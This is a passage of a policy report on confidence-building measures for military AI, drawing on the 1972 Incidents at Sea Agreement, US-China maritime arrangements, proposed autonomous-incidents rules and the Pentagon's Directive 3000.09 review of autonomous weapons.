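Complaints sometimes got quick results. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, Soviet ships obstructed American and Japanese crews who were trying to recover the wreckage. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports that the United States protested under the agreement and the obstruction stopped. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that US pilots, too, had changed how they intercepted Soviet bombers because the Soviets had objected at the annual meetings.

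### How much difference it made

Pedrozo, citing a retired American admiral, reports that incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. These figures are rough because it is unclear what each side counted as an incident. Winkler also describes a substantial drop over the first decade but gives no yearly counts.

Some of the drop might have happened anyway. Incidents had already become much rarer from late 1968 through 1969, before any talks, and then increased again in 1970. Governments also tend to negotiate when things are unusually bad, and the early 1970s were a period of détente. The October 1973 war in the Middle East offers better evidence that the agreement helped. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides, and they had no serious incidents.

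The agreement did much less when the two sides disagreed about where ships were allowed to be. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped the American cruiser *Yorktown* and destroyer *Caron* off Crimea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own. The American ships were asserting a right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships cross a country's territorial waters peacefully, but Moscow denied that they had this right in the Black Sea. The 1972 rules applied to the high seas. More importantly, each side knew exactly what the other was doing and objected to it, so the collisions were not caused by a misunderstanding. The two governments later dealt with the dispute by agreeing on a common interpretation of the law.

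More recently, Russian pilots have resumed some of their earlier practices. In February 2017 an attack aircraft flew within 200 yards of the destroyer *Porter* in the Black Sea at more than 500 knots. The annual meetings still continued, and the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) records one in May 2021. Other Western navies have adopted similar agreements. The European Leadership Network's *Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* counted 12 between NATO members and Russia, though Poland and Romania had none.

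### The United States and China

The United States and China have had a weaker arrangement since 1998, when they signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It set up regular talks but contained none of the detailed rules in the 1972 agreement. The Americans wanted to use the talks to work out procedures for ships and aircraft, while the Chinese wanted to discuss broader political and military disputes.

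On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off the island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island, where China held the crew for eleven days. Officers discussed the collision under the 1998 agreement at a special meeting in Guam that September, but most other military contacts lapsed for more than a year.

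Better rules might not have prevented it. Redden and Saunders found that the existing rules for ships were adequate and that pilots usually intercepted each other safely without written ones, but that China sometimes chose not to comply. China considers American surveillance within 200 nautical miles of its coast hostile and illegal, while the United States considers it routine and lawful. China hoped to make the United States give up these missions by making them more dangerous, a tactic Redden and Saunders compare to what the strategist Thomas Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance". A state that uses the risk of an accident to put pressure on another has little reason to join an effort to reduce that risk.

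Pedrozo, a former US Navy lawyer who helped with the 1998 negotiations, opposed a Chinese version of the 1972 agreement, arguing in part that most of the harassment came from civilian agencies and private boats. In March 2009 two Chinese cargo ships, working with three government vessels, tried to snag the underwater listening cable of the American surveillance ship *Impeccable* and then stopped in its path. An agreement between navies would not have covered the cargo ships.

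In 2014 the two countries nevertheless signed a memorandum on safe behaviour in encounters at sea and in the air. Incidents continued, as Horowitz and Paul Scharre acknowledge in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They found the agreements between India and China more encouraging. These did not prevent the Himalayan border clashes of 2020, but they had discouraged the use of firearms, and the soldiers mostly fought without guns, which probably kept the death toll down.

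### Neither navy stopped building

Before the first annual review in 1973, the leader of the American delegation, Vice Admiral "Blackie" Weinel, told his officers to take no interest in Soviet secrets. He said he did not care if the Soviets were building seventeen aircraft carriers, because "that's not what we are here for."

The US fleet had been shrinking since 1968 and continued to shrink after 1972. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *US Ship Force Levels*, the Navy had 933 active ships in June 1968, 654 in June 1972 and 521 in 1981. The command attributes the steep fall at the end of the 1960s to limits on the American role in Vietnam and to the retirement of ships from the Second World War. Under President Reagan the fleet grew again, to 594 ships in 1987, while the annual reviews continued.

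The CIA (1981) reported that the Soviet navy had new classes of heavily armed surface ships, nuclear submarines and naval aircraft, and four times as many missile launchers at sea. Soviet deployments to distant waters finally fell by about 15 per cent in 1987. Analysts interviewed for the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Seen Cutting Navy's Global Reach* suggested that Mikhail Gorbachev wanted to save fuel, that new commanders had different priorities, or that a more aggressive American strategy was keeping the fleet closer to home.

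The agreement may even have helped the Soviet navy grow. It was the only Soviet service with a direct relationship with its American counterpart, and Redden and Saunders note that the prestige may have helped it compete with the army for money. Pedrozo feared that a pact between the US and Chinese navies might similarly persuade Beijing to give its navy a larger share of the defence budget. Neither effect is proven, but I know of no budget or shipbuilding plan that either superpower cut because of the agreement, so its benefit was fewer dangerous encounters.

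The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which limited no weapons, also appears to have outlasted the treaties that limited nuclear weapons. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Miscalculation* that the United States and Russia are now without nuclear arms control for the first time since 1972.

### Measures proposed for AI

Military AI creates new ways to misread a rival. If an uncrewed aircraft crosses a border, the other side has to work out whether a commander sent it, the software chose the route or a sensor failed. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that states cannot be sure how a new technology changes the unwritten rules of warfare until someone has fought with it. They hope talks can speed up this learning, but doubt that Cold War measures will work today unless they are adapted.

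Horowitz and Scharre produced the fullest list of options a year later. They thought talk of an AI arms race was overblown, and worried more that armed forces would skimp on testing for fear of falling behind. In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, Puscas (2022) of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, proposed mapping the risks before choosing measures. A drone that strays into a neighbour's airspace during a crisis might alarm other countries, while a logistics program that misroutes supplies need not.

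OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

| Measure | What the state or company discloses | To whom | Misreading it could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Whether anyone ordered an action | The rival's leaders or commanders | Taking a malfunction for an attack |
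| Notice of deployments | Where autonomous systems will operate | Forces in the area | Taking a routine patrol for preparations for war |
| Markings | That software is controlling a vehicle | Anyone in sight or radio range | Taking a program's manoeuvre for a deliberate threat |
| Incident sharing | What went wrong in accidents and near misses | Other armed forces or developers | Taking a known fault for a hostile tactic |
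| System cards and testing procedures | A system's uses, limits and tests | Other governments or the public | Over- or underestimating what it can do |
| Content provenance | Who made a recording or image, and how they edited it | Anyone who receives it | Taking a forged order for a real one |
| Joint exercises | How each side would respond to an emergency | The participants | Taking emergency procedures for escalation |

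A hotline is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, the Chinese military declined a call from US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. Researchers offered various explanations, including that Chinese officers think such channels encourage the Americans to take more risks, and that nobody wants to bring bad news to a superior.

Incident sharing has a good record in aviation, where airlines learn from one another's near misses. As an example of what armed forces could share, Shoker and colleagues cite the US destroyer *John S. McCain*, where confusion over new touchscreen controls contributed to a collision that killed ten sailors. They do not settle what would count as an AI incident, or why a government would report one truthfully to a rival.

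In a system card, a developer describes what a model is for, where it fails and how it performed in tests. Because readers do not need access to the model, system cards reveal few technical secrets but are hard for outsiders to check. A rival might exaggerate what its system can do in order to deter an attack, or understate it to avoid alarm.

Forgeries are a more immediate problem. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender. Provenance tools attach a cryptographically protected record of where a file came from, while watermarks hide a pattern in the content itself. Forgers can remove some watermarks by compressing an image, or add watermarks to genuine material. A government could still attach provenance records to its own official messages, even if its rivals did not.

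Joint exercises range from tabletop crisis simulations to "red teaming", in which testers try to make a model behave in unintended ways. Rivals with little trust in each other may find even a simulation hard to organise.

### The proposed autonomous incidents agreement

The proposal that most closely follows the 1972 accord is the International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, put forward by CNAS. It would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near other countries' forces. States could also give notice before sending such systems into disputed areas, and their officers could consult each other afterwards, perhaps over a dedicated hotline. Horowitz and Scharre wanted a written text but did not think it had to be legally binding.

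They found an older precedent in prize law, which governed how warships and privateers treated other ships in wartime. A captain months from home could not ask for instructions, so governments set rules in advance for which ships to attack, how to identify them and what to do with the crews. An autonomous boat that loses its radio link also has to rely on rules set in advance, but unlike a captain, it cannot use common sense when they don't fit.

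States could also support the agreement by marking autonomous systems with lights, flags, paint or radio broadcasts, and by keeping them out of certain areas, such as demilitarised zones and airline routes. If negotiations failed, a state could still announce how its own systems would behave, for example that they would never fire first but would defend themselves. If every state made this declaration and meant it, no autonomous system would start a fight.

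### A drone boat approaches a warship

Suppose a destroyer patrolling disputed waters detects a rival navy's drone boat on radar, two nautical miles away and heading straight for it at 30 knots. The boat will reach the ship in four minutes, and it doesn't answer the captain's radio call. Silence from a crewed boat would look like defiance, but here it may only mean that nobody is aboard and the boat has lost contact with its base.

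The figures that follow are illustrative. Before seeing the approach, the captain puts the chance of an attack at 5 per cent. Nine in ten attacking boats would head straight for the ship, but so would one in ten harmless ones, perhaps to take photographs or because the software judges distances badly. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an attack is now

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32.

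If letting a real attack through is five times as bad as destroying a harmless boat, the captain should fire whenever the chance of an attack is above one in six, or about 17 per cent. The captain therefore fires, and the other navy, which ordered no attack, learns that a foreign warship has sunk one of its boats in peacetime.

Now suppose the two navies have agreed on a pattern of lights and a radio broadcast to show that a boat is under autonomous control. Harmless boats show these signals 95 per cent of the time, because equipment sometimes breaks, and attackers fake them 20 per cent of the time.

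| What the captain sees | Chance of an attack | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| A direct approach, with no signal ever agreed | 32% | Fire |
| A direct approach, with the agreed signal | 9% | Hold fire and call the other navy |
| A direct approach, with the agreed signal missing | 88% | Fire |

The signal saves the boat in the second row, but a harmless boat with a broken transmitter is in more danger than it would be without the agreement. The signal also stops working once more than about 40 per cent of attackers copy it, because the captain should then fire at boats that send it too.

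The signal's usefulness also depends on the level of tension. Under the same assumptions, it changes the captain's decision only if the initial chance of an attack is between about 2 and 10 per cent. Below that range the captain would hold fire anyway, and above it the captain would fire despite the signal. An agreed marking could therefore help in an uneasy peace, but it would do little for two countries on the brink of war.

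The captain would also want to know what the boat will do next. If the navies agree that autonomous boats turn away 500 metres from a warship, the captain has to wait until 32 seconds before impact to see whether a boat complies. Turning away at one nautical mile would leave two minutes. The US Navy could reject fixed distances in 1972 because its captains knew roughly what good seamanship required. Programmers need a number, so the fixed distances the Soviet Union wanted seem better for autonomous boats.

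A navy that wanted to harass its rival could also use a marking as an excuse, by switching on the lights, sending the boat in close and blaming the software. To prevent this, the agreement would have to hold navies responsible for their autonomous boats exactly as if a crew had been aboard.

### What states and companies have tried

As of late 2026, no two rival powers appear to have signed an autonomous incidents agreement or agreed on markings for autonomous vehicles. But some interest has come from the Chinese side. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, publicly called for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, and cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement as an example.

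Governments have mostly issued statements about their own intentions. Puscas counts national AI strategies as an early confidence-building measure, because governments can use them to show other states that they intend to field safe systems. But in 2022 few countries had a defence AI strategy, and fewer still had a plan for carrying it out. The United States and China have also reached an understanding that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, but it does not cover encounters between drones.

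Academics from rival countries already hold unofficial talks, known as Track II dialogues. These talks carry little risk because they commit nobody to anything. This also limits what they can achieve, although some participants may later enter government.

Companies have gone further than armed forces, but for civilian reasons, and their measures give a ship's captain no information about an approaching boat. OpenAI and other developers publish system cards. A coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC has developed technical standards for provenance. Public databases collect AI incidents, but in 2023 they relied mainly on news reports, and the similar database that the workshop suggested for international security had not been created.

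### Secrecy, software updates and private developers

States are reluctant to disclose what their weapons can do, and the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe for inspections applies to any disclosure that helps a rival plan an attack. Rules of behaviour avoid much of this problem because, as CNAS notes, other countries could watch whether a drone follows the rules without seeing its code. CNAS also suggests that states publish their general testing procedures but keep the results for particular weapons private.

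Even modest disclosures have drawbacks. Good advice on testing would help a rival build AI that fails less often, and Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether a reliable enemy system is worse than an unreliable one. The answer probably depends on the situation, since both navies benefit in a peacetime standoff if neither's drones malfunction, but in a war each would benefit if the other's did.

Predictable behaviour can also be a weakness. If autonomous boats always turn away at a known distance, a rival can force them off course by sailing towards them. Prize law posed a similar problem in the First World War. Submarines had to surface to follow it, which exposed them to attack, and this led to unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule for drones is more likely to last if following it rarely stops a navy from completing its mission.

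A navy can also update the software on a whole fleet of drones overnight. A rival with a notice describing last month's version might be worse off than one with no notice, since it would trust outdated information. Navies could make promises about behaviour rather than software versions, for example that a boat must turn away at one nautical mile whichever program it is running. They would then have to test each update against the rule before sending it out. Shoker and colleagues add that voluntary measures are easier to revise than treaties, and an annual review like that of the 1972 agreement would provide a regular occasion to revise them.

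Agreements on missile launches offer some support for keeping confidence-building measures narrow. Alberque and colleagues found that modest, clearly defined agreements between two countries to announce launches in advance have lasted, while broad and intrusive systems have often failed. They also recommend extending the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement on ballistic missiles, to cruise missiles, which suggests that definitions can become outdated even for physical weapons. The comparison with AI is limited because other countries can detect a missile launch but not a software update. A boat may also switch between human and autonomous control several times in one voyage, so any lights signalling that it is autonomous would have to switch each time.

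Private companies build most foundation models, so an agreement between governments may leave out the people who know the systems best. Shoker and colleagues reply that companies can carry out many of the measures themselves. They argue that developers can share safety research without giving away performance research, because the two are largely separate. That seems less true of weapons, where a program that is better at telling a warship from a ferry is both safer and more effective. Arms export rules also restrict what American companies can share with foreigners.

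A promise about how a navy will use an AI model has to come from the government that fields the system, because the company that makes the model cannot give it. That government could also accept responsibility for every vessel acting on its behalf, regardless of who wrote the software or owns the vessel. The rules would then have covered the cargo ships that blocked the *Impeccable*.

Advocates of disarmament may object that these measures do not limit the build-up of military AI. Horowitz and Scharre considered a stronger code of conduct, but warned that a country that cut its military AI programmes because it trusted others to follow the code would be vulnerable if they cheated. They expected states to prefer a less formal code that did not restrict what they could build.

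## The Pentagon's review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09

A government can review its own weapons without a rival's agreement, and international law already requires most governments to do so. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

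More than 170 states, including China and Russia, have joined Additional Protocol I, but the United States, India and Israel have not. Outside observers can name only about twenty states with a regular review procedure, including the United States, which has reviewed the legality of its weapons since 1974 under its own policy. The true number may be higher, because Article 36 doesn't require states to publish anything. A few governments describe their procedures, but findings on particular weapons are almost never published.

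Article 36 has little direct bearing on an arms race, because a lawful weapon passes review no matter how many the state then buys. It is also poorly suited to software, because engineers may change how a weapon picks its targets a month after a lawyer approves it.

The US Department of Defense adds a second review for some autonomous weapons. Its procedure is probably the most detailed that any government has published. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ash Carter issued Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", in November 2012, and a successor, Kathleen Hicks, signed a revised version on 25 January 2023. The directive is an internal order, so the department can rewrite it, and in June 2026 President Trump told it to do so within 90 days.

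### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines autonomous weapons essentially as this report has so far, and includes those that an operator supervises and can override. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

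A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a type of tank is not. Many homing missiles therefore count as semi-autonomous if crews fire them so that the intended target is the only one the missile is likely to find.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search for tanks one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator chose.

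Some weapons could also fall into either category. Anduril's Altius drones can apparently carry out a whole attack alone, but Just Security writes that their operators reportedly approve each target. The directive classifies a weapon partly by how its owners intend it to function, so the same drone might need senior approval in one unit and not in another. A foreign intelligence service could not tell which category the drone was in by watching it fly.

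### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Developers must design all these weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon but need not control it by hand. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the setting. A commander could therefore assess an area, release a weapon into it and let the weapon find its own targets. In a separate briefing, the Congressional Research Service (2026) states that the requirement does not mean a human is in the loop.

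Pentagon officials have not always been so clear about the directive. One claims in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under it a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text doesn't contain that phrase or one like it, and much of it is a procedure for approving weapons with nobody in the loop.

*New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, objects that neither version of the directive explains what level of judgment is appropriate. Some flexibility is reasonable, since an officer who switches on a missile interceptor with seconds to spare cannot deliberate like one who sends drones to hunt vehicles near a town. But almost any weapon could meet a standard loose enough to fit both cases.

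### Testing for an unstated level of safety

Developers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behaviour. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Later changes to the software require new tests.

The directive sets no failure rate. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as achieving the lowest possible risk.

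Whatever level officials choose, they may find it hard to prove that a weapon meets it. Suppose they would accept one mistaken attack in every 1,000 encounters with civilian ships. If test encounters are independent and the weapon makes no mistakes in *n* of them, the officials can be 95 per cent confident only when

0.999^*n* ≤ 0.05,

which means about 3,000 encounters without an error. Few navies would run that many trials at sea, so most would have to be simulations, which the directive encourages. Simulated enemies, however, use only the tricks that somebody thought to program. Strictly, an update that changes how the weapon recognises ships also sends the count back to zero.

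This work needs staff, but Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut its operational testing office by two-thirds.

### Senior approval, exemptions and the waiver

Some autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The first review mainly covers the design and test plans, and the second covers the test results, operator training and the final legal review. If the weapon uses AI, the officials must also confirm that it follows the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI.

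The directive exempts many kinds of weapons from senior approval. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment and not people. The 2023 revision extended the second exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment are also exempt.

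The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines. It also does not apply to the CIA, which, as Human Rights Watch (2023) points out, has played an active part in armed drone operations. Horowitz, whose survey experiments and proposals for confidence-building measures appear above, ran the Pentagon office that handled the revision. He told reporters that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, so early research does not need senior review. Breaking Defense noted that even the most advanced autonomous programmes, such as the Navy's *Sea Hunter* ship, were still experimental at the time.

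Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the new exemption relies heavily on the word "defending". Almost any shot by an armed drone deep in enemy territory could count as self-defence. A robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon without senior approval if it fired only at equipment, but that equipment could include enemy tanks, which usually have people inside.

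The revision also exempts "networked" defences, where the weapon is not at the site it protects. Breaking Defense reads this to mean that a weapon may keep firing after its remote supervisor loses contact. That reading is open to doubt, because the exemption covers only weapons designed so that an operator can intervene. However, the wording leaves unclear what should happen when the link fails.

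The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive neither defines that need nor limits how long a waiver lasts. As worded, it allows a waiver only of the senior review, so the weapon would still need testing and a legal review. But officials are most likely to invoke urgent need during a crisis or after a rival's breakthrough, when an arms race is most intense.

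### A drone boat goes through the procedure

Suppose the US Navy wants an armed drone boat for a strait where the enemy jams radio signals. Under Directive 3000.09, the way the boat chooses its targets determines whether it needs senior approval.

| What the Navy intends the boat to do | Category | Senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only vessels that an operator has picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
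| Attack a particular flotilla that an operator has picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Defend itself against enemy craft while an operator supervises | Supervised autonomous, defensive | No |
| Jam the radar of any warship it finds | Autonomous, non-lethal | No |
| Find and sink any missile boat of a given class | Autonomous | Yes, twice |

The Navy chooses the last design because jamming would cut an operator off from the boat. It can experiment with prototypes before any senior review, but it must send the plans to the three officials before formal development. The officials, advised by a working group from across the department, would check whether a commander can confine the boat to a stretch of water for, say, six hours, and whether it stops when the time runs out. They would also check how the design accounts for ferries and fishing boats, and whether lawyers have completed a preliminary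 review.

Engineers then build the boat and test it. If it keeps mistaking fishing boats for missile boats, the officials should refuse to let the Navy field it, or approve it only for waters closed to civilian traffic. If they approve it without restrictions and the Navy later wants to use it against landing craft in a harbour, the new targets and surroundings would probably require both approvals again. An update that only makes it better at recognising missile boats needs new tests but probably no new approval, so programme managers have a reason to describe changes as small.

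If war broke out after the first approval, with testing half finished, any of the four senior officials involved in the two reviews could ask for a waiver of the second. If the deputy secretary grants it, Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. The committees might therefore learn of the waiver only after the boats had been used in combat.

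### No published approvals or refusals

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive was first issued, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the senior review. Breaking Defense wrote that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that any that did had received a waiver.

The Pentagon has since become less forthcoming. In January 2023, when campaigners asked how often it had used the process, it replied that it could not comment on specific weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a senior defence official who said that August, "We have started that process", but added that the details were classified. In September a spokesperson declined to discuss any particular weapon. Nearly three years later, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions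 Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that the department was still largely unforthcoming.

The Pentagon had apparently begun a review under the directive by August 2023, but it has not disclosed what it reviewed or whether anything passed. There is no public case of the review stopping, delaying or changing a weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officials have not confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

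In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress required the Pentagon to give the defence committees a comprehensive report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of autonomous weapons. The following year's act required the reports to cover legal reviews as well. Legislators could learn from these reports what has been approved and deployed, but the reports will not necessarily be public.

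### A safety screen or a clearer path to approval

The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* presents the directive as a safety measure, meant to reduce failures that could lead to unintended attacks. This is reasonable, because three senior officials from separate offices must each agree before the department has spent most of the money, while the design is still cheap to change. A project manager who expects hard questions about fishing boats may deal with them before anyone asks, so the review could make weapons safer even if it never rejected one.

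Many specialists emphasise that the revision made approval easier. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that it seemed designed to give project managers a "green light", because they now know which criteria they have to meet. Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots said, "It's not a policy of self-restraint." The drafters don't really disagree. Breaking Defense reported that Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change" and stressed that it bans no weapon. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version and analysed the changes in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), told reporters that the old text had left officials unsure how to start a review and that the new one explained how to do so.

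According to an article in Lawfare, many people, including some inside the Defense Department, wrongly believed that the directive banned certain weapons. If so, the original directive may have produced some restraint by accident, since an engineer who thinks a weapon is banned is unlikely to propose it. Clearer rules would then have removed the one way the directive plausibly reduced the number of autonomous weapons. No one has measured this effect, and the officers concerned may have held back because they lacked the technology.

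The two readings are compatible. A good review rejects dangerous designs and gives commanders more confidence in the rest, so the armed forces could end up with safer weapons and more of them. The review would then reduce risk without restraining acquisition. Evidence of restraint would be a weapon that the Navy or Air Force wanted, could have built and abandoned because of the review, but the public record contains no such case.

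### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes this as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Previously, only a general departmental rule required officials to reissue, update or cancel directives every ten years.

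The White House argues that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors deployed autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. It wants agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and secure a lasting advantage over every adversary. It also maintains, as US officials did in 2018, that AI can make operations more precise and protect civilians. The memorandum still requires rigorous testing and systems that people can monitor and correct, and it holds commanders accountable. It requires the new directive to respect the chain of command but does not repeat the phrase about human judgment.

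Yearly review is easy to defend on technical grounds, since a policy on this technology may be out of date within six months, as Republican senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS. Rounds also wanted the discussion to cover what adversaries are doing, and the memorandum cites what competitors have deployed as one reason for faster adoption. This is an example of the security dilemma in a safety review, because the stricter the American procedure is, the more it looks like a handicap to officials who believe that their rivals have no such procedure.

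Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June. He doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks, and warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. Allied governments might close their bases or airspace to US forces in response. Adversaries would then have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. This argument should matter even to someone who cares only about military advantage, because on this view reliability is part of that advantage.

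Gallego asked for answers to six questions by 26 June, including whether US allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in their territory. He had not received a reply when NOTUS spoke to him the following week. He also worried that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Horowitz was less concerned about the rewrite because he trusted the armed forces to want weapons that work, but he thought Congress should write the human role into law.

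The Senate Armed Services Committee had already approved a bill on 10 June that would make the existing review a legal requirement. The bill would also require fail-safe controls, records of how weapons choose targets, and a database of failures and near misses. Liang notes that the same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon's discretion, and it was uncertain whether the Senate text would become law.

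### Whether the Pentagon has issued a new version

As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, neither an official announcement nor a report by an established news outlet appears to have confirmed that the Pentagon has issued the new directive. Just Security still described the update as pending on 24 July. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the text without releasing it. Some members of Congress should know whether the directive has changed, because a 2023 law requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days.

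The update's changes are therefore also unknown, including whether it keeps the senior reviews and the requirement for human judgment. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claimed in March that a Pentagon memo from January had "apparently" removed that requirement. This was probably mistaken, since the Congressional Research Service still listed it as current policy on 26 March. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

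### What a rival can learn from a published review

Foreign governments can read the 2023 directive but cannot see how American officials apply it. The text may ease fears of a runaway weapon, since it requires limits on the time and area in which a weapon operates. It gives much less reason to think the United States will build fewer weapons, because a government planning to build thousands could publish the same document.

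In the assurance game described earlier, a state holds back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Suppose Beijing thinks Washington is equally likely to hold back or build. Suppose also that a restrained government would publish a directive like this 90 per cent of the time, and one intent on building would do so 80 per cent of the time. Reading the directive should then raise Beijing's confidence in American restraint only from 50 to about 53 per cent, which is still too low for Beijing to hold back.

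Suppose the Pentagon announced that it had refused a weapon it could have built. To use invented numbers, if a restrained government would do this 40 per cent of the time and a government intent on building such weapons would do it 10 per cent of the time, Beijing's confidence in American restraint should rise from 50 to 80 per cent, enough for Beijing to hold back. A published refusal is more convincing than a published procedure because a government that wants the weapon gives up more by refusing it.

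Each year, the Pentagon could publish how many systems it reviewed, rejected and exempted by waiver, without revealing how any weapon works. These counts would reveal far less than an inspection, although a rival would still have to trust that they were accurate. Human Rights Watch has called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers, mainly to protect civilians, but the same openness would also help reassure rivals. Yearly revision of the rules weakens that reassurance, because a rival that trusted this year's rules would have to consider that next year's might be looser.

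Unlike the United States, China and Russia have a legal duty under Article 36 to review new weapons. Neither appears to have published anything comparable to Directive 3000.09, with named officials, approval stages and exemptions. They may have strict internal procedures, but American planners cannot rely on them without seeing them. According to Just Security, in February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, an attack drone that can reportedly find, choose and strike targets without an operator. No Russian review of the drone is public, and if one took place, it did not prevent the deployment.

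## Ethical guidelines of the Pentagon and of AI companies

Directive 3000.09 requires officials to confirm that an AI weapon follows the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI. Neither those principles nor the limits that some AI companies place on military uses of their products are law, but either can stop a weapon if someone with the power to refuse it takes them seriously. That person is often whoever writes the contract. In early 2026, the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, the AI company Anthropic, had a dispute over what their contract should say.

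### How a guideline can restrain people

A defence ministry can turn a principle into a contract requirement, so that a supplier who ignores it loses the sale. A supplier can likewise set a usage policy, the terms on which customers may use its product. Only the ministry and the supplier can enforce the requirement or the policy, and they can also agree to delete either one.

Armed forces can also train people to follow a guideline. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports a test of this in an American infantry brigade in Iraq. The researchers surveyed 397 soldiers before the brigade's leaders held discussions of film clips about battlefield ethics, and another 421 three months afterwards. The share who admitted damaging private property unnecessarily fell from 13.6 to 5 per cent, and the share willing to report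 a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36 to 59 per cent. There was no untrained comparison group, so changes in the fighting may explain part of the difference. Soldiers may also have been less willing to admit misconduct after the training.

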